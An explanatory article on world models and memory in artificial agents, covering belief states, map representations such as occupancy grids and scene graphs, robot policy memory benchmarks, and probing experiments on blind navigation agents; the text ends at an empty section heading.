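# Internal world models and memory compression in artificial agents

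## What a world model is, and what it costs to store and consult

A world model is anything inside an agent that can be used to predict the consequences of actions in the agent's environment. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a computer program, and its environment is whatever it can act on and get information from. A floor plan in a delivery robot's memory is a world model because anyone who consults it can work out that the left-hand door leads to the kitchen. A pattern of activity in a neural network may also be a world model, even if nobody designed the network to contain one. Researchers in robotics, psychology and machine learning use the term for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists predictors of physical dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called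 world models.

An agent has limited memory and time, so every world model leaves out most of the world. For any such model, from a hand-drawn floor plan to a trained network, we can ask what the agent keeps, what it drops, how fast it can use what it keeps, and who else can read it.

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its classic form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head, he wrote, can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. It translates outside events into symbols, infers other symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations so that their sum follows the height of the tide. Craik thought that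 only "cheapness, speed, and convenience" determine which of two similar systems serves as the model of the other, which is why nobody uses Atlantic liners to test designs for toy boats. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates. *What are mental models?*, an overview of research on reasoning, credits the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce with a similar proposal in 1896, in which a reasoner performs mental experiments on a diagram.

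### The agent and its environment

The usual formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step t, the environment is in some state sₜ, the agent receives an observation oₜ, and the agent takes an action aₜ. The transition function p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action (the "Markov" property). The history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A policy π(aₜ | hₜ, g) is the rule, written or learned, that the agent uses to choose an action given its history and its goal g.

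An environment is partially observable when an agent's current observation does not determine the environment's state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in a large office building whose wheels sometimes overshoot and whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so it needs some memory. It could store its whole history of observations and actions, but that history grows with every step. It can instead keep a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the environment given that history.

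When the agent takes action a and then observes o, it computes its new belief b′ from its old belief b:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the action leads. The factor in front of it corrects the prediction using what the agent then observes, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row and a goal in cell 3. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three cells look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and an agent that runs into an end wall stays put. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4, moves east, and does not see the goal. To be in cell 1 now, it must have started in cell 1 or 2 and slipped, which has probability 0.1 × ⅓ + 0.1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.07. Cells 2 and 4 get 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.3 each. The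 remaining ⅓ is the probability of being in the goal cell, which the observation rules out. Rescaled, the belief is (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent is then probably in cell 4, east of the goal, and has good reason to move west.

The agent stores only four numbers however long it wanders, and remembering its past observations as well would not help it work out where it is. But it needs the transition function to update those numbers, and it needs one number for every possible state, which quickly becomes too many to store. In a building with 100 rooms and 150 doors, where any door may be locked, the robot's position and the doors together allow 100 × 2¹⁵⁰ states, more than 10⁴⁷. Practical systems therefore approximate the belief, for example with a bell curve or a limited set of sample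 states, as Zhu explains.

### Describing the present and predicting an action

A state representation encodes how the environment is now. A pin on a floor plan, for example, can show where a robot is but not what will happen if it drives forward. Some researchers nevertheless call this kind of encoding a "world model". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images and, somewhere in the middle, encodes the robot's position in a simplified floor plan. Under the paper's definition, that encoding can already count as a world model, and the effects of actions are left to future work. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) also requires the internal state to change over time in a way that predicts what comes next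 and to reflect the consequences of the agent's actions. The stricter definition is more useful here because people often mistake evidence that a network encodes the present for evidence that it can predict the results of an action.

Learning to predict events well does not guarantee that a system learns what actions would cause. A system might learn from security footage of a building where a porter props open the fire door just before each delivery. It may come to predict deliveries from the open door very well, and still be wrong about what would happen if a robot opened the door. Kim makes the general point, which is standard in the study of causation, that without further assumptions or data from interventions, a record of what happened does not determine what other actions would have caused.

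### Enough for prediction, enough for control

A summary of the past is sufficient for a purpose if, for that purpose, an agent can predict or decide as well from the summary as from the whole past. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely for a function φ that compresses a history h into a summary φ(h).

To be sufficient for prediction, the summary φ(h) must give the same probabilities for the next observation o′ as the full history h, whatever the action a: P(o′ | h, a) = P(o′ | φ(h), a). Ni and colleagues also require that the summary predict the expected reward, and that the agent can update it from the old summary, the action and the new observation. The summary is sufficient for control if any two histories with the same summary have the same Q*(h, a) for every action, where Q*(h, a) is the total reward an agent can expect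 if it takes action a after history h and acts optimally from then on.

Ni and colleagues show that a summary which passes the prediction test, reward included, also passes the control test, and that the converse can fail. It is easy to see why. Suppose every room in a building has its own wallpaper. A robot that is to predict what its camera will show when it returns to a room must remember the wallpaper. A robot that delivers the post can forget it, because no delivery goes better or worse for it. (A robot that hangs wallpaper is another matter: what is sufficient for control depends on the goal.)

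A summary built only to predict observations can drop information needed to predict reward. Suppose someone tells the robot at the start of the day which of two identical-looking parcels is urgent, and nothing it sees later depends on the answer. If its summary drops that fact, the robot can deliver the wrong parcel first. Kim makes the same point in general form, and adds that an exact belief state is enough to predict both observations and reward when the transition, observation and reward models are known.

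*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an even smaller summary, which separates two histories only if their optimal actions differ. This is enough information for an agent to act well, but too little to learn from, even in simple environments. Someone who already knows the best actions can give the agent such a summary, but an agent that still has to discover them needs distinctions that will later be redundant.

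### Storage cost and access cost

The storage cost of a representation is the memory it occupies. In the building with 100 rooms and 150 doors, the post robot could store a map that lists the two rooms each door joins. Or it could store a table that gives the next room to enter for each pair of different start and goal rooms, which makes 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries. Seven bits are enough to name one of 100 rooms. At two rooms per door, the map takes 150 × 14 = 2,100 bits, while the table takes 9,900 × 7 = 69,300 bits, 33 times as much.

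The access cost is the time or computation the agent needs to get an answer from the representation when it must act. The robot can find its next move in the table with a single lookup, but with the map it has to search for each route. It lists the rooms one door away, then those two doors away, and so on until it reaches the goal, then traces its way back. In the worst case it checks every door from both sides, 300 checks in all.

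If someone locks a door, the robot changes one entry on the map but has to recheck every route in the table that used the door. If the average route runs through five doors, the average door lies on 9,900 × 5 ÷ 150 = 330 routes. If the locked door was the only link between two wings of 50 rooms each, 5,000 entries now send the robot towards a door it cannot open.

The robot's designer has to trade off storage, speed and ease of revision, and the right balance depends on the building. The table is justified if the robot makes thousands of trips before another door is locked. If doors lock every hour, the map is better. In that case the robot might even store nothing and check each door when it gets there, which is roughly what the roboticist Rodney Brooks recommended.

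Computer scientists know the same trade-off in general form. Karczmarz and Sankowski (2024), in *Fully Dynamic Shortest Paths in Sparse Digraphs*, describe two extremes. A program can compute the shortest paths for all n² pairs of n places in advance and reply in constant time, or it can prepare nothing and search the network at each query. Their own method lies in between, doing more work per query than a lookup but less work after each change than a full recomputation. *All-Pairs Shortest Paths in O(n^2) time with high probability* (2011) describes an algorithm by Demetrescu and Italiano that maintains all the answers. Its update time is proportional to the number of shortest paths and near-candidates for shortest paths that a change creates or destroys.

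The 9,900 entries can also be compressed. From a room with three doors, the 99 possible goals fall into three groups, one for each door, and neighbouring goals mostly fall into the same group. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015), a survey, describes systems that use this on road maps, where a full table of first moves would take too much space. The systems group destinations that share a first move into rectangles and store the rectangles instead, with no loss of information.

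A robot that only ever goes to the post room needs just 99 entries, one per starting room. These take less storage than the map and are as quick to consult as the big table, but they no longer work if the post room moves. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between planning with a model and relying on stored values, which are remembered totals of the long-run reward from each action. *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* describes stored values as a way to avoid demanding search that leads to poor choices when goals or distant parts of the environment change. According to *Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit*, a computational study, an agent with a separate transition function has the advantage that it can use one copy for many goals and can find detours.

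Whenever the big table's entry for start A and goal B is B itself, a door joins A and B. If the table holds shortest routes, a reader can recover all 150 doors from it, so by the definition above it contains a world model, even though nobody put a map in it. The 99-entry table reveals at most 99 of the doors. There is a related theorem about general agents, on a much larger scale.

### Probes and interventions

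Reading the robot's table takes patience but no special method, because a person chose its format. A trained neural network holds what it has learned in a format that no one designed. For each input, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activity, and researchers have to work out what those numbers represent.

The standard tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on the network's activity to test whether a given fact can be read from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, writes it as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activity at some layer, W and b are numbers that the researcher fits, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. To learn whether a robot's network encodes which wing the robot is in, a researcher would record the activity at many moments, label each with the true wing, fit the probe on most of them and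 test it on the rest. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who described such probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), stressed that probes do not affect the network and only measure how well a linear rule can separate the cases. If a probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form too complicated for the probe.

A probe may succeed because the fact was already readable from the network's input. Li and colleagues therefore count a world model as learned only if an equally simple probe on the raw input fails. As a further control, they suggest replacing the network's early layers with a random function and running the probe again.

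Even a fact that the network itself computes may have no effect on its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output is the second value alone, because the other two have a weight of zero. For the input 2, 3, 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, but changing that value from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9.

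Changing the 5 to 50 is an intervention, a deliberate change to a network's internal activity, made to see whether its behaviour changes as expected. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) names the disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of probing and describes interventions as the response. Li and colleagues retell a well-known case, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. So the neuron affected the tone of the text, though it did not determine the next character. A network may also use an internal model only part of the time. Li and colleagues mention one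 that was trained on the board game Othello and encodes the position on the board, but still relies on various brittle rules of thumb to predict moves.

Interventions take more work than probes, and a failed one is hard to interpret. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. A probe found spatial information in both. In Chameleon-7B, changing the activity along a single direction had the expected effect. In the part of BAGEL that interprets its input, intervening on one direction or a larger set did not selectively affect spatial tasks, and removing the larger set damaged the control tasks more. The paper's explanation is that BAGEL's spatial information is entangled with its general abilities, so removing it damages them too. If that is right, the failed intervention is not evidence that BAGEL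 ignores the information the probe found.

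## Robots that keep no map and robots that build one

A post robot that stores nothing and tries each door when it gets there never has an out-of-date map. Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued for such robots in his essay *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Jordanous (2020) recounts in a retrospective that he wanted to remove explicit representations and engineered environments from his experiments and, taking evolution as his guide, build robots from independent layers of reactive behaviour.

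One of the robots in the essay had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers. The lowest layer stopped the robot when something was straight ahead and steered it away from anything close. The second made the robot wander by choosing a new random direction about every ten seconds. The third picked a distant spot, suppressed the wandering and steered the robot there, correcting for any detours the lowest layer caused. The layers were small programs with timers and a few stored values, so the robot had a little memory, but it had no central description of its surroundings for the layers to share.

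Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. The program that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm's program monitored the wheels and began to reach once they stopped turning. A conventional design would have connected the two programs through a stored fact ("there is a can in front of me"), whereas Herbert relied on its physical position in front of the can.

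Brooks thought it better "to use the world as its own model". A robot that relies on a stored model must spend time building it before it can act. The model starts to go out of date as soon as something moves, so the robot must keep matching it against sensor readings, and each matching error corrupts it further. Brooks's robots store almost nothing and get any fact they need by sensing the world again.

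The usual objection to robots that keep no map is that a robot can only look at what is in view. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, in *Doing without Representing?* (1994), called some problems "representation-hungry", including those that involve absent or nonexistent things. Suppose someone puts a key in one of four drawers and closes them all. A robot that remembers where the key is has to open only that drawer. Without that memory it can still search, and it will open two and a half drawers on average if it never repeats one, but to avoid repeats it has to remember which drawers it has tried.

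### Robot policies with and without memory

Many robots now run on a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. The policy is a single trained network, unlike Brooks's hand-written layers, but it often has just as little memory. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) report in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* that the well-known policy OpenVLA receives one image at a time, and that three other policies receive the last two, six and sixteen images respectively.

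Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, ran the drawer test on a real robot. They started with π0.6, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that acts only on what it currently sees. It picked the right one of four drawers 25% of the time and correctly judged whether to add another scoop of coffee 50% of the time, which is what guessing would give in each case. A version with memory did well on both kinds of task.

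Cherepanov and colleagues built 90 simulated tasks, 80 of which hide information the robot needs. In one family, the robot sees a coloured cube and must later pick out the matching cube from several. They trained π0.5, an earlier model in the same series, on 14 of the tasks without any history, and it succeeded 21% of the time. On the seven tasks that require choosing among equally likely candidates, it succeeded in 33 of 140 attempts, while random choices with perfect movement would average 35.3 successes. Random movements succeeded once in 4,500 attempts across the whole suite, so the policy had clearly learned to reach and grasp. The result suggests that the policy was guessing, but one that chose slightly better than chance and sometimes failed at the movement could get the same score. The result also comes from a single training run with 20 attempts per task.

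Memory helps a good deal, though how much depends on its form. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the policy π0.5 with fourteen kinds of memory on 16 simulated tasks. Without memory, the policy succeeded 17.9% of the time. The best variant, which keeps image features from moments spread evenly over the past, reached 44.5%. Short written notes on the current step raised success to 32.7%. Variants that compressed the past into an internal state of fixed size reached at most 22.4%, which Dai and colleagues attribute to unstable training. But Cherepanov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed-size memory of 64 tokens (vectors that the network processes as units) raised another policy's success on five tasks from 42% to 84%. On 18 tasks outside its training, success rose from 7% to 23%. So the poor result in *RoboMME* probably has more to do with how the memory was added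 than with fixed-size memory in general.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, have since reached 49.2% on the *RoboMME* tasks by combining a compressed summary of the past with retrieved images. People scored 90.5%, but their job was easier because they only chose the next step from a list while a flawless planner moved the arm. In Dai and colleagues' tests on a physical arm, the robot succeeded in 4 of 40 attempts without memory and 25 of 40 with the sampled images.

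Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RMBench*, propose measuring how much memory a task needs by the smallest number k for which some policy can act optimally on the goal, the current observation and k past observations it chooses. Brooks's advice suits tasks with k = 0. In the Put Back Block task, the robot moves a block from its pad to the centre of the table, presses a button and returns the block to its original pad. Here k = 1, because one earlier observation is enough to show which pad that was.

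π0.5 managed Put Back Block in 11% of attempts, and Mem-0, a policy that Chen and colleagues designed with several separate memories, in 90%. Over all nine *RMBench* tasks, the policies without explicit memory averaged between 5.7% and 10.4%, and Mem-0 averaged 42.0%. Mem-0 also learned from labels that mark where each step of a task ends, so memory may not explain the whole gap. A better test is to take the memory away from the same policy. When Chen and colleagues removed the one stored image of the starting scene, success on Put Back Block fell from 90% to 35%.

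The same experiment also supports Brooks's warning about stale models. In another task, the robot covers coloured blocks with lids and then uncovers them in a set order. Mem-0 succeeded in 68% of attempts with the stored image and 92% without it. Chen and colleagues explain that in this task the image duplicated information the policy kept elsewhere, and biased the policy towards the scene at the start of each step while the lid kept moving. Torne and colleagues found that on tasks that need dexterity but no memory, their policy with memory only matched the one without.

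Consulting memory also takes time. A robot has a few hundred milliseconds to decide on its next movement, and Torne and colleagues point out that a network cannot easily process ten minutes of video in that time. Their policy therefore keeps at most 54 seconds of images and relies on a short written summary for anything older. With both, it can clean a kitchen, which requires remembering events for up to fifteen minutes. The summary worked much better than a full list of past instructions. If the robot failed three times to pick up a bowl, the summary left out the failures, while the list contained the same instruction three times, which rarely happened in the demonstrations the robot had learned from.

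On this evidence, Brooks was right about tasks with k = 0 but wrong to expect his approach to work on other tasks. Better memory will not fix every remaining failure, though. All the policies in *RMBench* failed every attempt at a task that requires the robot to press buttons a certain number of times, partly because a press barely changes what the camera sees.

### Building a map while finding one's place in it

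A robot that has to find its way around a large building needs a map, since a minute of images is little use for this. If nobody supplies a map, the robot has to build one. It must know its own position to place an obstacle correctly on the map, but it needs the map to work out its position. Estimating the map and the position together is called simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM.

In probabilistic terms, SLAM extends the belief state to cover the map as well. The robot wants to know

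p(x₁, …, xₜ, m | z₁, …, zₜ, u₁, …, uₜ)

where x₁ to xₜ are its positions so far, m is the map, z₁ to zₜ are its sensor readings and u₁ to uₜ are its movements as the wheels measured them. An exact belief is again too large to store, so most systems look for the most probable combination of map and positions. A common method treats the positions as points joined by measurements. In one dimension, the system chooses the positions that minimise

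Σ (dᵢⱼ − (xⱼ − xᵢ))² / σᵢⱼ²

where dᵢⱼ is the measured displacement from position i to position j, and σᵢⱼ is the uncertainty of that measurement.

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor from a lift to a window and back. Its wheels measure 20.0 m on the way out and 19.2 m on the way back, so it calculates that it is still 0.8 m short of the lift. Then its camera recognises the lift door right beside it. If the robot treats the camera's reading as exact and gives both wheel measurements equal weight, the best estimate of the corridor's length is 19.6 m, which leaves an error of 0.4 m in each direction. The window moves 0.4 m on the map, and everything the robot mapped along the way shifts in proportion. Roboticists call this step loop closure.

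Loop closure is also the riskiest step. In a building where the fourth and seventh floors look alike, a robot that mistakes one lift door for the other will merge the two floors on its map. SLAM systems compare each proposed match with the other measurements and reject any that do not fit. Brooks complained that a robot must keep its model consistent with what it senses, which is a fair description of what most of this software does.

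### Grids, graphs of places and scene graphs

Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced the occupancy grid in the 1980s. It divides space into small cells and stores the probability that each cell is occupied. Each sensor reading raises or lowers the odds. If a sensor is right 70% of the time, every "occupied" reading multiplies the odds by 7/3, so a cell that starts at 50% goes to 70%, then 84%, then 93%. If the robot sees a chair ten times and someone then takes the chair away, the robot needs ten "empty" readings to bring the cell back to 50%. Engineers usually cap the odds so that the map can change faster.

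Grids take a lot of memory. A space of 100 m by 100 m by 3 m at a resolution of 5 cm has 2,000 × 2,000 × 60 = 240 million cells, or 240 megabytes at one byte per cell. Halving the cell size multiplies both numbers by eight. (Software can save much of this by storing large empty or solid regions as single blocks.)

In return, the robot can check whether any point is free with a single lookup, and can check a planned arm movement by looking up the cells the arm would pass through. Combined with a rule for how motor commands move the robot, the grid is a world model, because the robot can use it to predict whether driving forward would cause a collision. But the robot cannot use it to predict what happens when it pushes a door. The grid also doesn't record which cells belong to the same chair, so no one can look up how many chairs there are. Finding a route is slow too, because even a single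 horizontal slice has four million cells to search.

A graph of places stores only locations and the connections between them, like the post robot's list of rooms and doors. Maja Matarić, a student of Brooks, built one into a robot called Toto around 1990. Toto represented each landmark as a small behaviour linked to those of neighbouring landmarks. Finding a route through such a graph takes little computation, but the graph doesn't record how wide a doorway is or whether there is now a box in the middle of the room.

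A 3D scene graph adds layers of nodes, typically connecting a building to its rooms, each room to the places in it, and each place to nearby objects. The space with 240 million grid cells might need only a few hundred nodes. Even if each of 300 nodes has a description of 1,000 four-byte numbers, the descriptions take 1.2 megabytes, a two-hundredth of the grid's size. The robot can quickly find every mug in the kitchen, or the chair nearest the printer. But if the graph stores each object only as a labelled box, the robot cannot tell whether a trolley would fit under the table, because the box includes the space between the legs. Many robots therefore use a graph to plan and keep a small grid of their immediate surroundings to avoid collisions.

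### Choosing the detail of a map by task

Whoever builds a scene graph has to decide what counts as an object. *Clio* (Maggio, Chang et al., 2024) gives the example of a piano. A robot moving the piano can treat it as one object, but a robot playing it needs the separate keys, and one tuning it also needs the strings and pins. Earlier systems merged pieces that looked similar enough, using a threshold set by the user. Clio instead starts from a list of tasks in plain language and tries to build the smallest map sufficient for them.

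It does this with the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one thing while keeping what it reveals about another. Let X be the many small segments into which software divides the scene, Y the tasks, and X̃ the groups of segments that go into the map. Clio looks for the grouping that minimises

I(X; X̃) − β I(X̃; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is low when the map keeps few distinctions between segments. The second rewards the map for what it reveals about the tasks, and β sets the exchange rate between the two. (Rate-distortion theory, a close relative, scores the loss with a fixed measure of error instead of a second variable.)

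For example, a scene might have eight equally likely segments, four of them piano keys and four of them patches of a rug, and the tasks might be to move the piano and to roll up the rug. If the map keeps all eight segments separate, I(X; X̃) is 3 bits, because singling out one of eight takes three yes-or-no questions. I(X̃; Y) is 1 bit, because each segment belongs to one of two tasks. If the map has just two objects, a piano and a rug, I(X; X̃) falls to 1 bit and I(X̃; Y) stays at 1, so the map drops two bits of detail without losing any information about the tasks. If the map merges everything into one object, both terms are zero. The objective is therefore 3 − β for eight objects, 1 − β for two and 0 for one, and two objects minimize it whenever β is greater than 1.

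If we replace "move the piano" with four tasks, one for each key, keeping the keys separate and the rug whole makes both terms 2 bits. The objective is then 2 − 2β, which is lower than 1 − β whenever β is greater than 1, so the same formula now favors keeping the keys.

Trying every possible grouping would take too long, so Clio merges segments step by step. It starts with each segment as its own group and computes the cost of merging each pair of neighbours:

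dᵢⱼ = (p(x̃ᵢ) + p(x̃ⱼ)) × D[p(y | x̃ᵢ), p(y | x̃ⱼ)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when both groups are relevant to the same tasks in the same proportions, so merging two patches of rug loses no information about the tasks. In the two-task version of the example, merging a key with a patch of rug loses (⅛ + ⅛) × 1 = 0.25 bits, a quarter of the total. At each step, Clio makes the merge that loses the least information, and it stops when the next merge would lose more than a set fraction of the total. Segments in separate rooms have no links between them, so Clio can process each room separately instead of regrouping the whole building whenever the robot sees something new.

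Clio uses CLIP, a network that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers that a program can compare, to determine which segments matter to which tasks. Clio treats a segment as irrelevant if its similarity to every task falls below a cut-off. The user no longer has to decide how similar two pieces must look to count as one object, but someone still has to choose this cut-off and the stopping point.

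Maggio and colleagues tested Clio in an apartment, an office, a cubicle and a large building. They also ran it on a laptop carried by Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and Spot used the map to pick up objects they named in ordinary language. Clio built its maps in real time, and they report that leaving out irrelevant objects saved space and made the robot more accurate at its tasks. The gain in accuracy is plausible, since the robot has fewer wrong objects to choose from.

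The map is useful only for the tasks on the list. A robot that mapped a room for the task of moving a piano has to look at the room again before it can play the piano. If CLIP fails to match an object to the wording of a task, the map omits the object without warning.

### What an engineer can read from a map

An engineer can read an explicit map without a probe. They can draw a slice of an occupancy grid and compare it with the room, or search a scene graph for the mug and see which room it is recorded in. If the map shows a wall that does not exist, the engineer can delete it, and the robot will start planning routes through that space. This is also an intervention, but here the engineer knows in advance which numbers to change.

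Some map entries remain hard to read. A cell at 50% may be one the robot has never seen or one where its readings conflict. The CLIP description of an object is a list of numbers that a person can't interpret until a program compares it with phrases.

The memories of the robot policies differ in the same way. People can read a note like "pick up the green cube at [63, 152]", where the numbers are a position in the camera image, but not stored image features. Dai and colleagues also show that such notes control what the robot does. When they replaced a trained model's notes with correct ones from the simulator, the same policy's success rate rose from 32.7% to 84.1%. Part of that gain comes from telling the policy the right next step, which goes beyond remembering the past. When the robot had to insert a peg into a box, correct notes only raised success from 3.3% to 15.6%, because the arm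 was not precise enough to follow them.

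## Maps found in the memory of navigation agents that cannot see

Engineers chose the format of every map in the previous section. By 2020, researchers had also trained neural networks that navigated unfamiliar houses almost perfectly without a mapping component, but nobody knew how the networks did it. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a network builds a map as a side effect of learning to navigate.

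An animal can often find its way without a map, for example by following landmarks or a smell. Wijmans and colleagues ruled out such cues by giving their agents no vision, hearing, touch or smell. Each agent moves through a simulated copy of a real house and senses only its own motion, which the simulator adds up to give the agent its position and heading relative to where it started. The agent also receives the coordinates of its goal ("5 m north and 2 m west of the start") and remembers its last action. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10° to either side, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

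The agent's memory is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a general-purpose recurrent network. It carries 3,072 numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each observation. Nothing in the arrangement of these numbers corresponds to space. In training, the agent received a reward for every step that shortened the remaining route and a bonus for stopping at the goal. Training did not require it to draw or predict a map. The reward contained some information about walls because the simulator computed it from the true shortest route, but the agent receives no reward during the tests.

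Wijmans and colleagues tested the agent in 18 houses it had never entered, so that it could not rely on memorised layouts, and its memory was empty at the start of each trip. Coordinates were measured from the agent's starting point, so the same numbers referred to a different place on every trip. When they instead trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes and always succeeded there, but it never succeeded in a new house.

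### How well the blind agents navigate

The blind agents reached the goal on 95.1% of 1,008 test trips. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, measured as the average over all trips of

Sᵢ × dᵢ / max(dᵢ, lᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 if trip i succeeded and 0 if it failed, dᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and lᵢ is the distance the agent walked. An agent that walks 16 m where 10 m would have been enough scores 62.5% for that trip.

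For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues ran a simple algorithm that heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall until it gets round. They told it at each wall whether to turn left or right. It always reached the goal, but even with this help its efficiency was only 46%. The algorithm, much like Brooks's robots, needs hardly any memory, so the blind agents were evidently doing something more. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, had about the same success rate as the blind agents (94.0%) but took much more efficient paths (83.0%).

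The blind agents also learned to follow walls, and spent most of each trip near one. They have no bump sensor, but they can infer a collision when they try to move forward and their position hardly changes. Their input includes their current position but not their previous one, so the network has to remember the previous position to compare the two. A linear probe on the agent's memory identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for random guessing. A probe restricted to ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers was still 96% accurate.

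A map requires more than a record of the last collision. To find out how far back the agents' memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt it at each step from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance improved until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent walks 89 m on average. This test somewhat exaggerates how much memory the task requires, because the agents had not trained with a shortened memory and might have behaved differently if they had. Agents trained with a limit from the start did better at the same k, but even with 256 steps, the highest limit that was feasible to train, they did not match the agents with unlimited memory.

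### Moving one agent's memory into another

The agents use old information, but it might be a record of the route rather than a map. In 1973 the psychologist Emil Menzel studied a similar question in chimpanzees. Someone carried a chimpanzee around a field and showed it where food was hidden. When released, it took shortcuts between the hiding places instead of retracing the route.

In an experiment by Wijmans and colleagues, one agent walks from a start S to a goal T in an unfamiliar house. The researchers copy the 3,072 numbers in its memory at T and use them as the starting memory of a second agent, which has the same sensors and the same type of network. They place the second agent at S and send it to T. The second agent has learned to use such a memory by trial and reward in other houses, but it has never been in this one, so anything it knows about the house at the start comes from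 the first agent.

With the transplanted memory, the second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This comparison overstates the transplant's benefit, because the second trip takes place only if the first one succeeded. Leaving out the first agent's failures would alone raise its score to about 66%. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started with either an empty memory or one produced by an untrained network as the researchers moved it along the same path. The transplant beat both by 13 points in path efficiency and 4 points in success. The two controls did equally well, so an LSTM has to be trained before passing along the route gives it a useful memory.

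The second agent did equally well when it had to go back from T to S. It also skipped loops the first agent had walked, and sometimes crossed ground the first agent had not, for example by cutting diagonally across a room. The evidence for this last ability is weaker. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's path, which is little more than one step. On the way back, the average distance was 0.55 m.

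The transplant is partly an intervention, because it changes a network's memory and makes the network behave differently. It also works like an elaborate probe, because the network whose behaviour changes is a second one that has trained on such memories. The experiment shows that the first agent's memory contains enough information for shortcuts, but not that the first agent would use the information that way itself. Wijmans was also fairly cautious about this, saying in a Georgia Tech news item that the result shows that the hypothesis is true, "or at the very least along the right direction".

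### Drawing a map from the memory

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, the decoder, to draw a map directly from an agent's final memory. The map was an occupancy grid of 96 × 96 cells that marks where the agent could walk, and the decoder only had to fill in cells within 2.5 m of somewhere the agent had been. They scored each map by dividing the area where it overlaps the true map by the total area the two cover together. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained networks moved along the same paths. For two regions of equal size, a score of 32.5% means they share about half their area, and 12.5% means a little over a fifth.

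Some of the decoder's drawings include walls the agent never touched. When an agent had walked close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. But the decoder had trained on many houses and could have learned that corridors have two walls. Wijmans and colleagues accept that predicting unvisited places requires both the agent's memory and knowledge of how houses are usually laid out.

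The untrained control only partly deals with this problem. A decoder that has learned typical house layouts can draw a plausible floor plan around any path it can recover from the memory. If training only makes the memory preserve the path better, the decoder will draw better floor plans even if the memory doesn't represent walls. Training the same decoder directly on the list of positions and collisions would test this. If the resulting floor plans were just as good, the memory would be closer to a record of the agent's movements and collisions than to a map.

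The agents also had an easier task than a robot that uses SLAM, because the simulator always gave them their exact position, so they never had to correct an accumulated error when they returned to a familiar place. In a further experiment, Wijmans and colleagues removed the second agent's position and heading readings, so that it had to track its position from the transplanted memory and its own actions. It often succeeded on trips of up to 5 m. This requires predicting where its next step will take it, which is close to using a world model in the strict sense. However, 5 m is a short distance, and the return trip was easier partly because the agent could make progress just by turning round and walking forward.

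### What the agents forget

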